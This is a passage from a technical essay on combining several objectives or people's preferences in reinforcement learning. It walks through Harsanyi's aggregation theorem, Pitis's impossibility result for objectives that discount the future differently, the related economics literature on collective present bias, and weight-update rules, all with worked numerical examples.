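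The condition fails for two people whose preferences are exactly opposed. Suppose Bob's utility is always 10 minus Alice's. With a weight of 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the sum is 3V₁ + (10 − V₁) = 2V₁ + 10, where V₁ is Alice's utility. Weights of 2 and 0 produce the same ranking, and so do weights of 0 and −2. It is therefore impossible to tell from the robot's entire ranking whether it gives Bob a quarter of the total weight, ignores him or works against him.

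Philosophers disagree about whether the weights amount to a comparison between Alice's welfare and Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey thought they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi that anyone who satisfies the axioms must act as if they had made such comparisons, even if they lack the facts needed to make them.

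### The Sen–Weymark objection

Harsanyi believed that his theorem supported utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) recounts the economist Amartya Sen's reply that the result was "primarily a representation theorem". Sen meant that the theorem sums numbers that represent preferences over lotteries but does not show that these numbers measure how well off people are.

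To see the difference, suppose we could measure well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. Alice is indifferent between a guaranteed 25 and a coin toss between 100 and 0. If her utility is 1 at a well-being of 100 and 0 at a well-being of 0, it must be 0.5 at 25. Bob has the same attitude to risk, and both have a weight of 1.

| Outcome | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
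|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome, but the sum of utilities is the same for both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem supports utilitarianism only if utility is a linear function of well-being. If utility rises more slowly at higher levels of well-being, as here, the result is prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. Under the theorem, the attitude to risk in each person's well-being still determines the attitude to inequality between people.

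Weymark added in 1991 that even the linear form depends on a convention, the use of expected-utility numbers. He argued that these numbers are convenient but that the axioms don't require them. If none of Alice's utilities are negative, we can square the value of each whole lottery, instead of averaging the squares, without changing her ranking of prospects. But the aggregate value is then no longer a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's numbers.

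Harsanyi replied, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen was engaged in a "camouflage operation". Anyone who accepts the axioms will choose policies by a weighted sum of utilities, so Harsanyi thought they gained nothing by refusing to call those utilities welfare. Greaves concedes that this misses Sen's point, which was to ask whether the sum that guides policy is a sum of well-being.

Bernoulli's hypothesis would close the gap. It holds that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Utility would then be linear in well-being, but Alice would have to be indifferent between a certain 25 and a coin toss between 50 and 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Broome's view that the hypothesis is implausible at first sight, but they suggest an indirect defence. If outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good, the theorem requires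 everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This defence gives only weak grounds for calling a cautious person mistaken.

Fleurbaey and Mongin begin instead with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and a Pareto condition. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities, which must rank riskless outcomes the same way as total well-being. If individual levels of well-being can vary independently enough, the two sums can agree only if each person's utility is linear in that person's well-being. Any other observer who meets the axioms must then also use a weighted sum of well-being, though not necessarily with equal weights.

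The argument is valid, but its assumption excludes people like Alice and Bob in the table. No weighted sum of their utilities ranks all certain outcomes by total well-being, so the extension doesn't exist for them. A utilitarian who cares only about totals can therefore reject the Pareto condition for lotteries and remain a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin have shown what utilitarians must believe if they accept Harsanyi's axioms, but haven't given them a reason to accept those axioms.

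Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. She suggests that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better for someone, but "well-being" had no definite scale on which one difference was twice another, just as one box can't be called twice the size of another until we say whether size means length or volume. Harsanyi chose a scale based on lotteries, and there was no better reason to call any other scale the real one. But health economists, for example, use a different scale. They rate a condition at one half if two years in it are as good as one year in good health, and these ratings need not agree with a scale derived from attitudes to risk. Greaves also accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

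Mongin (1994) proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities at once, and argued that it answered at least one of Sen's major objections. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but still found their defence of Harsanyi normatively inadequate.

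The objection matters a great deal for Alice and Bob but little for the taxi, whose objectives of punctuality and low energy use don't stand for anyone's welfare. A developer can cite the theorem to justify ranking prospects by a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, but not to support the claim that the robot maximises their combined well-being.

### What the theorem justifies in reinforcement learning

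Linear scalarisation means multiplying each objective's reward by a fixed weight and training the agent on the total. Pitis complains that designers often combine objectives without a clear justification. Harsanyi's theorem justifies linear scalarisation for anyone who accepts its premises, because every aggregate ranking that satisfies them is a weighted sum.

It also changes how we should see Vamplew and colleagues' complaint that linear scalarisation misses good compromises. In the earlier example with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a coin toss between the two lopsided policies gives each person an expected return of 5, compared with 4 under the even policy, so strong Pareto ranks the toss higher. Under the expected-utility axioms, at least one of the lopsided policies must be as good as the toss. So every rule that satisfies strong Pareto and the expected-utility axioms rejects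 the even policy.

The justification applies only if each objective's expected return matches that objective's preferences over lotteries. Suppose a taxi passenger would accept a certain delay of five minutes to avoid a 10 per cent chance of a thirty-minute delay. A reward of −1 per minute misrepresents this preference, because it ranks the gamble, with its expected delay of three minutes, above the certain delay. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a weighted sum that includes this reward. Conversely, Pitis notes that if a designer applies a nonlinear function to each utility before adding, as in the power-mean family of rules, the individual values and the aggregate value can't all be expected utilities.

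The theorem also requires Alice, Bob and the robot to assign the same probabilities to what will happen. It doesn't determine the weights. A robot that gives Alice a thousand times as much weight as Bob satisfies even strong Pareto, whatever scales are used to measure their utilities. Peitler and Schlag need further axioms to determine the weights, including one that prevents the ranking from depending on who holds which preferences.

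Finally, the theorem combines the values of whole prospects, whereas linear scalarisation usually combines rewards at each step. The two are equivalent if the objectives share a constant discount factor γ. If r₁ and r₂ are Alice's and Bob's rewards at step t, their weighted contribution to the total is

w₁γᵗr₁ + w₂γᵗr₂ = γᵗ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂),

so the agent can learn from the single Markovian reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, the contribution is w₁0.9ᵗr₁ + w₂0.5ᵗr₂, and the ratio between the two multipliers changes at every step.

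## Why a fixed weighted sum fails when objectives discount the future differently

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Playing earns 0.5 under the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the pleasure of play comes mostly from today. Working earns 0.3 under the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9 because the benefits of work arrive late, so tomorrow's work is worth nearly as much as today's.

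If both objectives have a weight of 1, the value of a plan is the sum of its two returns.

| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, so the agent plays today. Tomorrow it faces the same plans with the same values, and playing once before starting work is again the best. An agent that re-plans every day therefore never works, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans. (Working once and then playing for ever would be worse still, at 0.80, but the agent never has a reason to do that.)

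The values of single steps, as seen from today, show where the reversal comes from.

| When | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| The day after | 0.125 | 0.243 |

Today the agent prefers working tomorrow to playing tomorrow, by 0.27 to 0.25. When tomorrow comes, it prefers playing, by 0.5 to 0.3. Its preference reversed although it learned nothing in between, which violates dynamic consistency, even though each objective satisfies that axiom on its own.

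Predicting its own delays wouldn't help the agent if its choice tomorrow doesn't depend on its choice today. Playing today then has no effect on later steps, and it has a value of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for working today. Both objectives have a weight of 1, but the agent behaves exactly as if work had a weight of 0.

A designer could stop the procrastination by giving play a weight below 0.6, which would make it worth less than 0.3 even today. But the agent would then never play, and the reversal would return as soon as play became more rewarding.

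### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the trouble isn't specific to these rewards or weights. The theorem concerns an agent with at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two. Each objective satisfies the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency. No aggregate ranking of prospects can then meet all of these conditions:

- The expected-utility axioms.
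- Dynamic consistency.
- Pareto indifference.
- Unrestricted domain: there is an aggregate ranking for every set of objectives that satisfy the axioms, including objectives that conflict and discount the future differently.
- Sensitivity, which excludes weights of 0.

Pitis treats the last two as technical conditions, but unrestricted domain is substantive because it is what allows Alice and Bob to have different discount factors.

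### The proof

Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows one of two continuations, Π or Λ. Let D₁ be the amount by which Alice values Π above Λ after the action, and let D₂ be the corresponding amount for Bob. The proof calculates in two ways how much the aggregate value of aΠ exceeds that of aΛ before the action.

One way is to split the aggregate into its objectives and then move forward in time. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate difference before the action is w₁ times Alice's difference plus w₂ times Bob's. By the Bellman equation for each person, the difference before the action is the discount factor times the difference after it. The reward for a is the same in both plans and cancels out. The result is

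w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

The other way is to move forward in time and then split the aggregate. The aggregate is also dynamically consistent, so it has a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ. Its difference before the action is γ_Σ times its difference after the action, and Harsanyi's theorem turns this into

w₁γ_ΣD₁ + w₂γ_ΣD₂.

Both expressions describe the same quantity, so they must be equal for every pair of continuations. If Bob is indifferent between the two continuations and Alice is not, D₂ is 0 and the equation reduces to w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ. If Alice is indifferent and Bob is not, it reduces to w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ. Sensitivity ensures that neither weight is 0, so γ₁ = γ_Σ = γ₂. Alice and Bob must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts unrestricted domain.

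It remains to find the two pairs of continuations. Pitis uses unrestricted domain to choose objectives that rank three policies in opposite orders, for example with these values after the action:

| Continuation | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Garden all week | 4 | −1 |
| Do laundry all week | 0 | 0 |
| Cook all week | −1 | 1 |

A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of gardening and a 50 per cent chance of cooking is worth 1.5 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Laundry is worth 0 to both, so only Bob is indifferent between it and the lottery. If the chance of gardening falls to 20 per cent, with cooking making up the rest, the lottery is worth 0 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob, so only Alice is indifferent.

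The contradiction also appears in the original example if we add the option of resting, which has zero value under both objectives. Suppose the agent plays today and then does the same thing forever.

| What follows today's play | Sum after today | Sum including today |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 3.2 |
| Play | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rest | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing rest with work adds 3 to the later sum and 2.7 to the full sum, which requires an aggregate discount factor of 0.9. Replacing rest with play adds 1 to the later sum and 0.5 to the full sum, which requires a factor of 0.5, so no single discount factor fits both.

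The proof considers one state and one action at a time, so if Alice's and Bob's discount factors differ for even one action in one state, and continuations like these are available there, no aggregate can satisfy the axioms. The proof also uses the same weights before and after the action, which assumes that the aggregate ranking does not depend on the past.

### Which cases escape

Equal discount factors avoid the contradiction. The equations then hold for any weights, and the agent can maximise a single weighted reward.

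An aggregate can also give a weight of 0 to every objective but one, or to every objective that doesn't have a particular discount factor. In the work and play example, that means ignoring work or play. Sensitivity rules this out. Negative weights satisfy sensitivity but don't help, because a weight of −0.5 cancels from the equations just as a weight of 0.5 does.

Pitis extends the result to agents that choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for better ones, and notes that generative models such as large language models randomise by nature. Developers commonly combine such agents by adding their utilities, which causes the same problem when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis includes this extension because it is relevant in practice, but concedes that there are simple counterexamples to the choice rule behind it.

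### Present bias in groups

Economists encountered this problem decades earlier. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) trace it to Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964, who found it hard to derive a constant discount rate for a planner whose citizens discount the future differently.

In an example from Jackson and Yariv, a couple shares every reward and ranks options by the sum of the partners' utilities. One partner has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.8. Together they prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, with total utilities of 20 and 19.5. But they prefer 15 in two days to 10 tomorrow, with totals of 13.35 and 13. The couple is less patient when a choice involves the present, a pattern economists call present bias.

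This happens because the impatient partner's part of the sum shrinks faster. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5 and their weights are equal, the sum multiplies the value of a shared reward by 0.70 for the first step of delay, 0.76 for the second and 0.81 for the third. The multiplier keeps rising towards Alice's 0.9. Jackson and Yariv prove that a weighted sum is present-biased whenever people have the same utility for each period's consumption and at least two people with different discount factors have positive weights.

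If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum weights a reward delayed by t by 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience. Jackson and Yariv therefore suggest that a person who seems inconsistent may be combining several motives, each consistent on its own. Pitis treats procrastination the same way in an example.

The problem can remain even when people don't have to share every reward, so that impatient people can consume early and patient people late. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied efficient divisions of this kind. They assumed that each consumer has a constant discount rate and accepts larger gambles when richer, but found that the representative agent, an imaginary consumer who stands for the whole group, has a discount rate that declines over time. They concluded that such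 groups shouldn't discount their collective investments at a constant rate.

### Stationarity and dynamic consistency

Many of the economic results concern stationarity, which compares streams at a single date, whereas Pitis's theorem concerns dynamic consistency, which compares rankings made at different dates. Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013) explain in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* that any two of stationarity, dynamic consistency and time invariance imply the third. They give the example of someone who prefers one apple on her 21st birthday to two apples the next day, but on every other occasion would wait a day for the second apple. Her preferences violate stationarity, but she can still stick to all her plans.

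Pitis's axioms assume time invariance, because the ranking of prospects in them does not depend on the date. Under time invariance, preferences that violate stationarity are also dynamically inconsistent, so the economic results apply directly to the robot.

Stéphane Zuber came closest to Pitis's theorem. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), he found that a social ranking that satisfies a Pareto condition can be both time consistent and independent of the past only if individual utilities are additive and the ranking follows a linear combination of them. If the ranking must also be stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber considered real preferences unlikely to meet these conditions. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011), he examined the consequence for macroeconomic models, which generally assume a stationary social ranking.

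### Why a compromise discount factor fails

Zuber allows each person to have a separate consumption stream. Jackson and Yariv instead assume one stream for everybody, which makes their impossibility result harder to prove because fewer alternatives are available. They require a collective utility function that is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent, but they don't assume it is a weighted sum. By time consistent they mean that it is stationary and that periods in which two streams are identical don't affect how the streams are ranked.

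Such a function must have a single discount factor. Jackson and Yariv prove that it must be the discount factor of some member of the group. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that the collective ranking is the same as theirs.

Averaging Alice and Bob's discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5, to get 0.7 doesn't work as a compromise. An example adapted from Jackson and Yariv shows why. Suppose a change of plan adds 47 to their shared reward today, subtracts 140 from tomorrow's and adds 100 to the next day's.

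| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| Bob, 0.5 | 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 |
| Compromise, 0.7 | 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 |
| Alice, 0.9 | 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 |

Alice and Bob both want the change, but the compromise ranks it as worse than no change. Bob likes it because he gains immediately and cares much less about tomorrow's loss, while Alice likes it because she hardly discounts the gain on the last day. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a case for any discount factor that matches nobody's.

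Jackson and Yariv's theorem is stronger than Pitis's in one respect, because it applies to any fixed group whose members discount differently. Pitis's theorem assumes unrestricted domain, which means the rule must handle every possible group. But Jackson and Yariv leave out uncertainty and assume that each person has a constant discount factor, whereas Pitis covers lotteries and discount factors that vary with the state and action.

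### Voting

A group could also vote on each pair of plans. Even if everyone has the same utility function and only discount factors differ, the person with the median discount factor need not decide the outcome. Jackson and Yariv show this with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. Plan A leaves a steady stream unchanged. Plan B changes the stream's first three periods by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes them by +2, −6 and +3.

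| Voter's discount factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The voters at 0 and 1 prefer B to A, the voters at 0 and 0.5 prefer C to B, and the voters at 0.5 and 1 prefer A to C. The majority ranking is therefore cyclic, which violates transitivity, one of the expected-utility axioms. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces such cycles among some streams whenever there are at least three voters, they share a utility function, and no majority has the same discount factor. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the result for non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

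### Rewards that arrive at a random time

The impossibility arises even with a single reward instead of a stream. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) consider time lotteries, in which one reward arrives at an uncertain time. The group's members value the reward equally, but each discounts it at a different constant rate. If the group's ranking respects unanimous preferences, is stationary and is based on expected discounted utility, it must match one member's ranking.

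This result depends on uncertainty about when rewards arrive. If the dates are certain, any discount rate between the lowest and the highest in the group respects unanimous preferences. Jackson and Yariv likewise find that a compromise can work when there are only two periods or each stream contains only one reward. The compromise at 0.7 failed because the change of plan affected three periods.

Mu and colleagues propose keeping stationarity and giving up independence. For each person, they find the certain delay that is as good as a given lottery over delays, and then average these certain delays across people. Suppose a reward arrives either now or in ten steps, with equal probability. This lottery is as good as a certain delay of 3.74 steps for Alice and 1.00 for Bob. With equal weights, the group treats it as a delay of 2.37 steps. Adding one step to every option adds one to every average,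 so the group's order never reverses.

The rule violates independence when a coin toss decides whether the reward arrives immediately or the group faces one of the original options. The lottery and the certain delay of 2.37 steps were equally good, so independence requires the coin toss with the lottery to be as good as the coin toss with the certain delay. But the group treats the first as a delay of 1.05 steps and the second as a delay of 0.93. The rule also covers only single rewards, so a robot can't use it to rank whole weeks of gardening and cooking.

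The results differ in what the group ranks and in what they require of its ranking:

| Source | What the group ranks | Conditions on the group | Result if discounting differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gollier and Zeckhauser | Divisions of resources | Efficiency | The group's discount rate declines over time |
| Zuber | Separate streams for each person | Pareto condition, stationarity | Impossible |
| Jackson and Yariv | One shared stream | Unanimity, stationarity, independence across periods | One member's discount factor prevails |
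| Mu and colleagues | One reward at a random time | Pareto condition, stationarity, expected discounted utility | One member's ranking prevails |
| Pitis | Prospects | The five conditions above | Impossible |

### What people do when they choose for others

In a separate paper, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also tested how people combine other people's time preferences. Sixty participants acted as planners. Each made 38 choices between two options for paying a group of three, and these choices determined what other people in the laboratory earned.

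The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group members and calculated what each delayed payment was worth to them, so nobody had to wait. In one choice, one member had a discount factor of 0.2, another had 0.9, and the third received 80 in every case. The planner chose between 105 units immediately and 160 units one period later, then faced the same choice with both payments delayed by one more period.

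| Option | Values for the three members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 after one period | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total takes the early payment in the first choice and the late payment in the second. More than a third of the participants did so. Across all such choices, 75 per cent of the participants were present-biased, and only one of the sixty was time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

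The design makes the group members' preferences consistent, so any inconsistency must come from the planner. But participants usually saw the calculated values with no mention of time. The experiment therefore measures how people trade off gains to one person against losses to another, and provides little evidence about their attitude to delay. However, a control group that saw the dated payments and discount factors made statistically indistinguishable choices, which suggests that the presentation mattered little. Another limitation is that the classification rests on only six of the 38 choices.

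Denant-Boèmont and colleagues found the opposite pattern in groups that could talk. They asked 60 people in Rennes to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones in three sessions, four weeks apart. The participants decided alone and in groups of five, which discussed how they intended to vote and then voted by majority rule. Individuals were impatient and often inconsistent, but the groups were patient and highly consistent.

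This doesn't contradict the theorems, because each option was a single payment on a certain date, and a compromise discount factor can respect everyone's preferences over such options. The individuals were also often inconsistent, so they didn't satisfy the theorems' premises. Discussion may have changed what the members wanted, whereas an aggregation rule takes the objectives as given.

### The reply that one discount factor is correct

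Pitis raises a possible way to avoid the impossibility while keeping every axiom. Harsanyi's theorem requires Alice, Bob and the robot to use the same probabilities, and a designer can meet this requirement by replacing each person's probabilities with the best available ones. If there is also a correct discount factor, the designer could replace Alice's and Bob's with it, which would make them equal and remove the impossibility. Pitis leaves open whether such a discount factor exists.

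The comparison with probabilities is only partly convincing. If Alice discounts next year's flowers because she expects frost to kill them, she has a belief that evidence can correct. But people can also discount differently because their circumstances differ. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has, on average, about 50 per cent more years left to live than he does. If she cares more than he does about their savings in twenty years' time, neither of them is making a mistake.

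If everyone's discount factor is 1, as someone who considers all impatience irrational might propose, the total reward may be infinite in a task that never ends.

Imposing a discount factor also makes the robot follow corrected preferences instead of people's actual ones. Suppose the designer replaces Bob's discount factor of 0.5 with Alice's 0.9. Bob is indifferent between a dinner worth 1 tonight and one worth 2 tomorrow, since 0.5 × 2 = 1, and Alice doesn't care about dinner. The robot values tomorrow's dinner at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it makes Bob wait. It satisfies Pareto indifference for the corrected preferences but violates it for the actual ones, because both people are indifferent and the robot is not.

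A common discount factor also does not determine what the agent should do. In the work and play example, suppose the designer changes play's discount factor to 0.9 and keeps the rewards the same. Play then earns 0.5 at every step and work earns 0.3, so the best plan is to play for ever. The agent is now consistent, but its actions are the same as the procrastinator's.

The designer could instead reduce the reward for play to 0.1, so that playing forever is still worth 1.00. The best plan is then to work forever. Bob's original preferences don't determine which correction is right, because they don't include what he would want if he were more patient.

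The reply is more plausible for an autonomous taxi. Its objectives of punctuality and low energy use are parts of one operator's goal, so the operator can choose a single discount factor without overruling anyone and then set the rewards to match.

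## Letting the weights change with time

The procrastinator in the work and play example abandons its plan because it starts every day with the same weights of 1 and 1. If it lowered the weight of play by the right amount after the first day, it would want to work on the second day, as planned. Millner and Heal (2018) show in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that such an adjustment exists for any group that ranks plans by a weighted sum and whose members each have a constant discount factor. They argue that economists had missed this possibility by treating separate conditions on rankings over time as one.

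### Three conditions on rankings over time

Suppose an agent will spend today on activity a, and let c and d be two possible futures. Each condition below requires two rankings to match for every a, c and d.

| Condition | This ranking | must match this one |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Today's ranking of "a, then c" and "a, then d" | Tomorrow's ranking of c and d, after a |
| Time invariance | Today's ranking of c and d | Tomorrow's ranking of c and d, after a |
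| Stationarity | Today's ranking of "a, then c" and "a, then d" | Today's ranking of c and d |

The table contains only three different rankings, so any two of the conditions imply the third. The economist Yoram Halevy pointed this out in 2015 for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal extended it to whole streams.

In the work and play example, suppose c begins with a day of work, d begins with a day of play, and the two are identical afterwards. If the agent multiplies play's weight by 0.5 and work's by 0.9 after the first day, the rankings are as follows.

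| Ranking | Fixed weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, for today | Play (0.50 against 0.30) | Play (0.50 against 0.30) |
| Today's, for tomorrow | Work (0.27 against 0.25) | Work (0.27 against 0.25) |
| Tomorrow's, for tomorrow | Play (0.50 against 0.30) | Work (0.27 against 0.25) |

Stationarity depends only on today's rankings, which are the same in both columns, so it fails in both. The agent can still choose which other condition to keep. If its weights stay fixed, it satisfies time invariance but breaks its plans. If they change with time, it keeps its plans but violates time invariance.

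Work and play each satisfy all three conditions on their own. Millner and Heal conclude that people's individual choices can't show which condition their group should keep, so choosing among them is a normative matter.

The distinction also affects how we read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, in which only one of sixty planners counted as time consistent. Millner and Heal object that the experiment tested stationarity, because every planner made one-off choices between fixed streams. To test dynamic consistency, an experimenter would have to let the planner choose a stream, pay the group its first instalment, and then ask the planner to choose again between what remains of the streams. A planner who updated the weights would pass this test but fail Jackson and Yariv's.

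### How the impossibility theorem ignores the past

As Pitis notes, time invariance enters the impossibility theorem through the definition of a prospect, rather than as one of the five conditions. A prospect includes a starting state and a policy but nothing that happened earlier.

To explain what it means to rank prospects that start in different states, Pitis imagined a choice before the agent begins, when it doesn't yet know whether it will start in the kitchen or the garden. He then removed this imaginary first step, which is harmless only if the ranking doesn't depend on the past.

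If the ranking may depend on the past, each prospect has to include its history. Harsanyi's theorem then applies separately to each set of prospects with the same history, and gives each history its own weights. The robot can give Alice and Bob equal weight on Monday and unequal weights on Tuesday while satisfying Pareto indifference on both days.

### The weight-update rule

The impossibility proof compared two continuations of an action, which differ in value by D₁ for Alice and D₂ for Bob once the robot has acted. Before the action, their aggregate difference is

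w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

The proof kept the same weights after the action. If we allow new weights w₁′ and w₂′, and write γ_Σ for the aggregate's own discount factor, the same difference is also

γ_Σ(w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂).

As in the proof, the two expressions must be equal for every pair of continuations, so

w₁′ = w₁γ₁/γ_Σ and w₂′ = w₂γ₂/γ_Σ.

Each objective's new weight is its old weight times its discount factor, divided by a number that is the same for all objectives. This divisor doesn't affect how the robot ranks its options after the action, so we can set it to 1 for now.

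Pitis's possibility theorem states that the aggregate satisfies all five conditions if the agent updates the weights this way after every step and prospects include their histories. The update depends on the state and the action but not on the action's outcome. If the robot sows seeds, the new weights are the same whether the seeds sprout or frost kills them.

Millner and Heal derive the same rule for a group that shares one stream of consumption without uncertainty. If two streams have the same first period, that period cancels out when the group compares them today. Every later utility is then multiplied by one more discount factor today than it will be tomorrow, so tomorrow's weights have to make up the difference. After t periods, member i's share of the total weight is

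wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …),

where the w's are the starting weights. Millner and Heal prove that the group is dynamically consistent if and only if its weights follow this formula, and time invariant if and only if they stay constant. The group therefore can't satisfy both conditions if two members with different discount factors have positive weights. Their result assumes that the group uses a weighted sum, whereas Pitis derives the weighted sum from axioms and also allows discount factors that vary.

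### The procrastinator's second day

After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The agent's plans now have these values:

| Plan from the second day | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.25 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.375 | 2.187 | 2.56 |
| Always play | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Working at once is now the best plan, so the agent does what it intended to do. Each sum is 0.50 lower than the first-day value of playing for a day and then following the same plan. That difference is the value of the first day's play, which is over, so the order of the plans can't have changed.

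Pitis suggests that an agent must track past play in order to stop rewarding it. In this example the agent only needs to know the time, because both discount factors are constant and the weights on the second day would be the same if the agent had worked on the first day.

The agent needs to remember what it did only if the discount factors depend on its actions. Suppose an evening of gardening has a discount factor of 0.9 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob, and an evening of cooking has 0.6 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. After one evening of each, both weights are 0.54, so Alice and Bob count equally again. After two evenings of gardening, Alice's weight is 0.81 and Bob's is 0.36. The robot therefore has to know how many evenings it has spent on each job.

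### The drift towards the most patient objective

With constant discount factors, the weights move in only one direction. Play's weight falls by a factor of 1.8 relative to work's at every step, because 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Steps taken | Play's share of the weight | Reward play would need to match work's 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 5% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 107 |

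Since play earns 0.5, the agent chooses it on the first day and never again. After ten steps it would refuse even a day of play worth 100. The weight on play never reaches zero, so a large enough reward could still make the agent choose it, but the required reward grows without limit.

The speed of the drift depends on the ratio of the discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the less patient objective's relative weight halves about every 1.2 steps. With 0.99 and 0.98, it halves about every 68 steps.

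*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) finds the same drift in a group that pools its capital and decides how much to save and how much each member may consume. The model derives the updated weights, rather than assuming them, from the conditions for a Pareto-optimal division, where no member can gain without another losing. Impatient members consume more early on and patient members more later, which suits both. Over time, the most patient member's share of the weight approaches 100 per cent, and everyone else's consumption approaches zero or a subsistence minimum. Economists call this outcome Ramsey's conjecture.

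If Alice and Bob have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and start with equal weights, the robot would give Bob 5 per cent of the weight after five evenings. The consistency of the robot's plans doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

### Fixed weights on lifetime value

Millner and Heal also describe the rule using fixed weights. Suppose the robot ranks plans by adding up Alice's and Bob's lifetime values, both measured from the day it started work. After ten days, Alice's lifetime value is what she has already received plus 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times the value of her future. For Bob the multiplier is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The robot can't change what they have already received, so it acts as if Alice's future had a weight of 0.35 and Bob's a weight of 0.001, which are the weights the update rule prescribes.

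The same translation works in reverse. A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's futures equal weight every day acts as if the weight on Bob's lifetime value doubled at each step while the weight on Alice's rose by 11 per cent. No one could tell from Alice's or Bob's own choices which description is right, because a person with a constant discount factor ranks future streams identically under both.

Measuring from the robot's first day makes its choices depend on when it started. A robot that started yesterday and one that starts today may choose differently from the same options, because the first has already updated its weights. If an engineer resets the procrastinator's memory every night, it will start each morning with weights of 1 and 1 and never work.

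Some evidence suggests that households use changing weights. In 2014, Adams and colleagues tested models of household consumption. They strongly rejected the one in which all members discount at the same rate and have constant weights, and found considerable support for one in which weights change over time by the rule above. They described this as evidence that differences in discounting make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal point out that a household with these weights is dynamically consistent. The support for changing weights is also weaker than it sounds, because the second model includes the first as a special case and so must fit the data at least as well.

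### Adding the weights to the state

The reward for play now depends on how much time has passed, so it is no longer Markovian on the original states. We can again fix this by adding the relevant part of the past to the state, which is called state augmentation. If the state recorded the entire past, the number of states would grow exponentially with time. With only two actions, the procrastinator has more than a million possible histories after 20 days.

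Pitis's update rule makes it enough to store one number yᵢ for each objective. Each number starts at 1, and after every step the agent multiplies it by γᵢ/γ_Σ. With two objectives, the agent's reward is then

w₁y₁r₁ + w₂y₂r₂,

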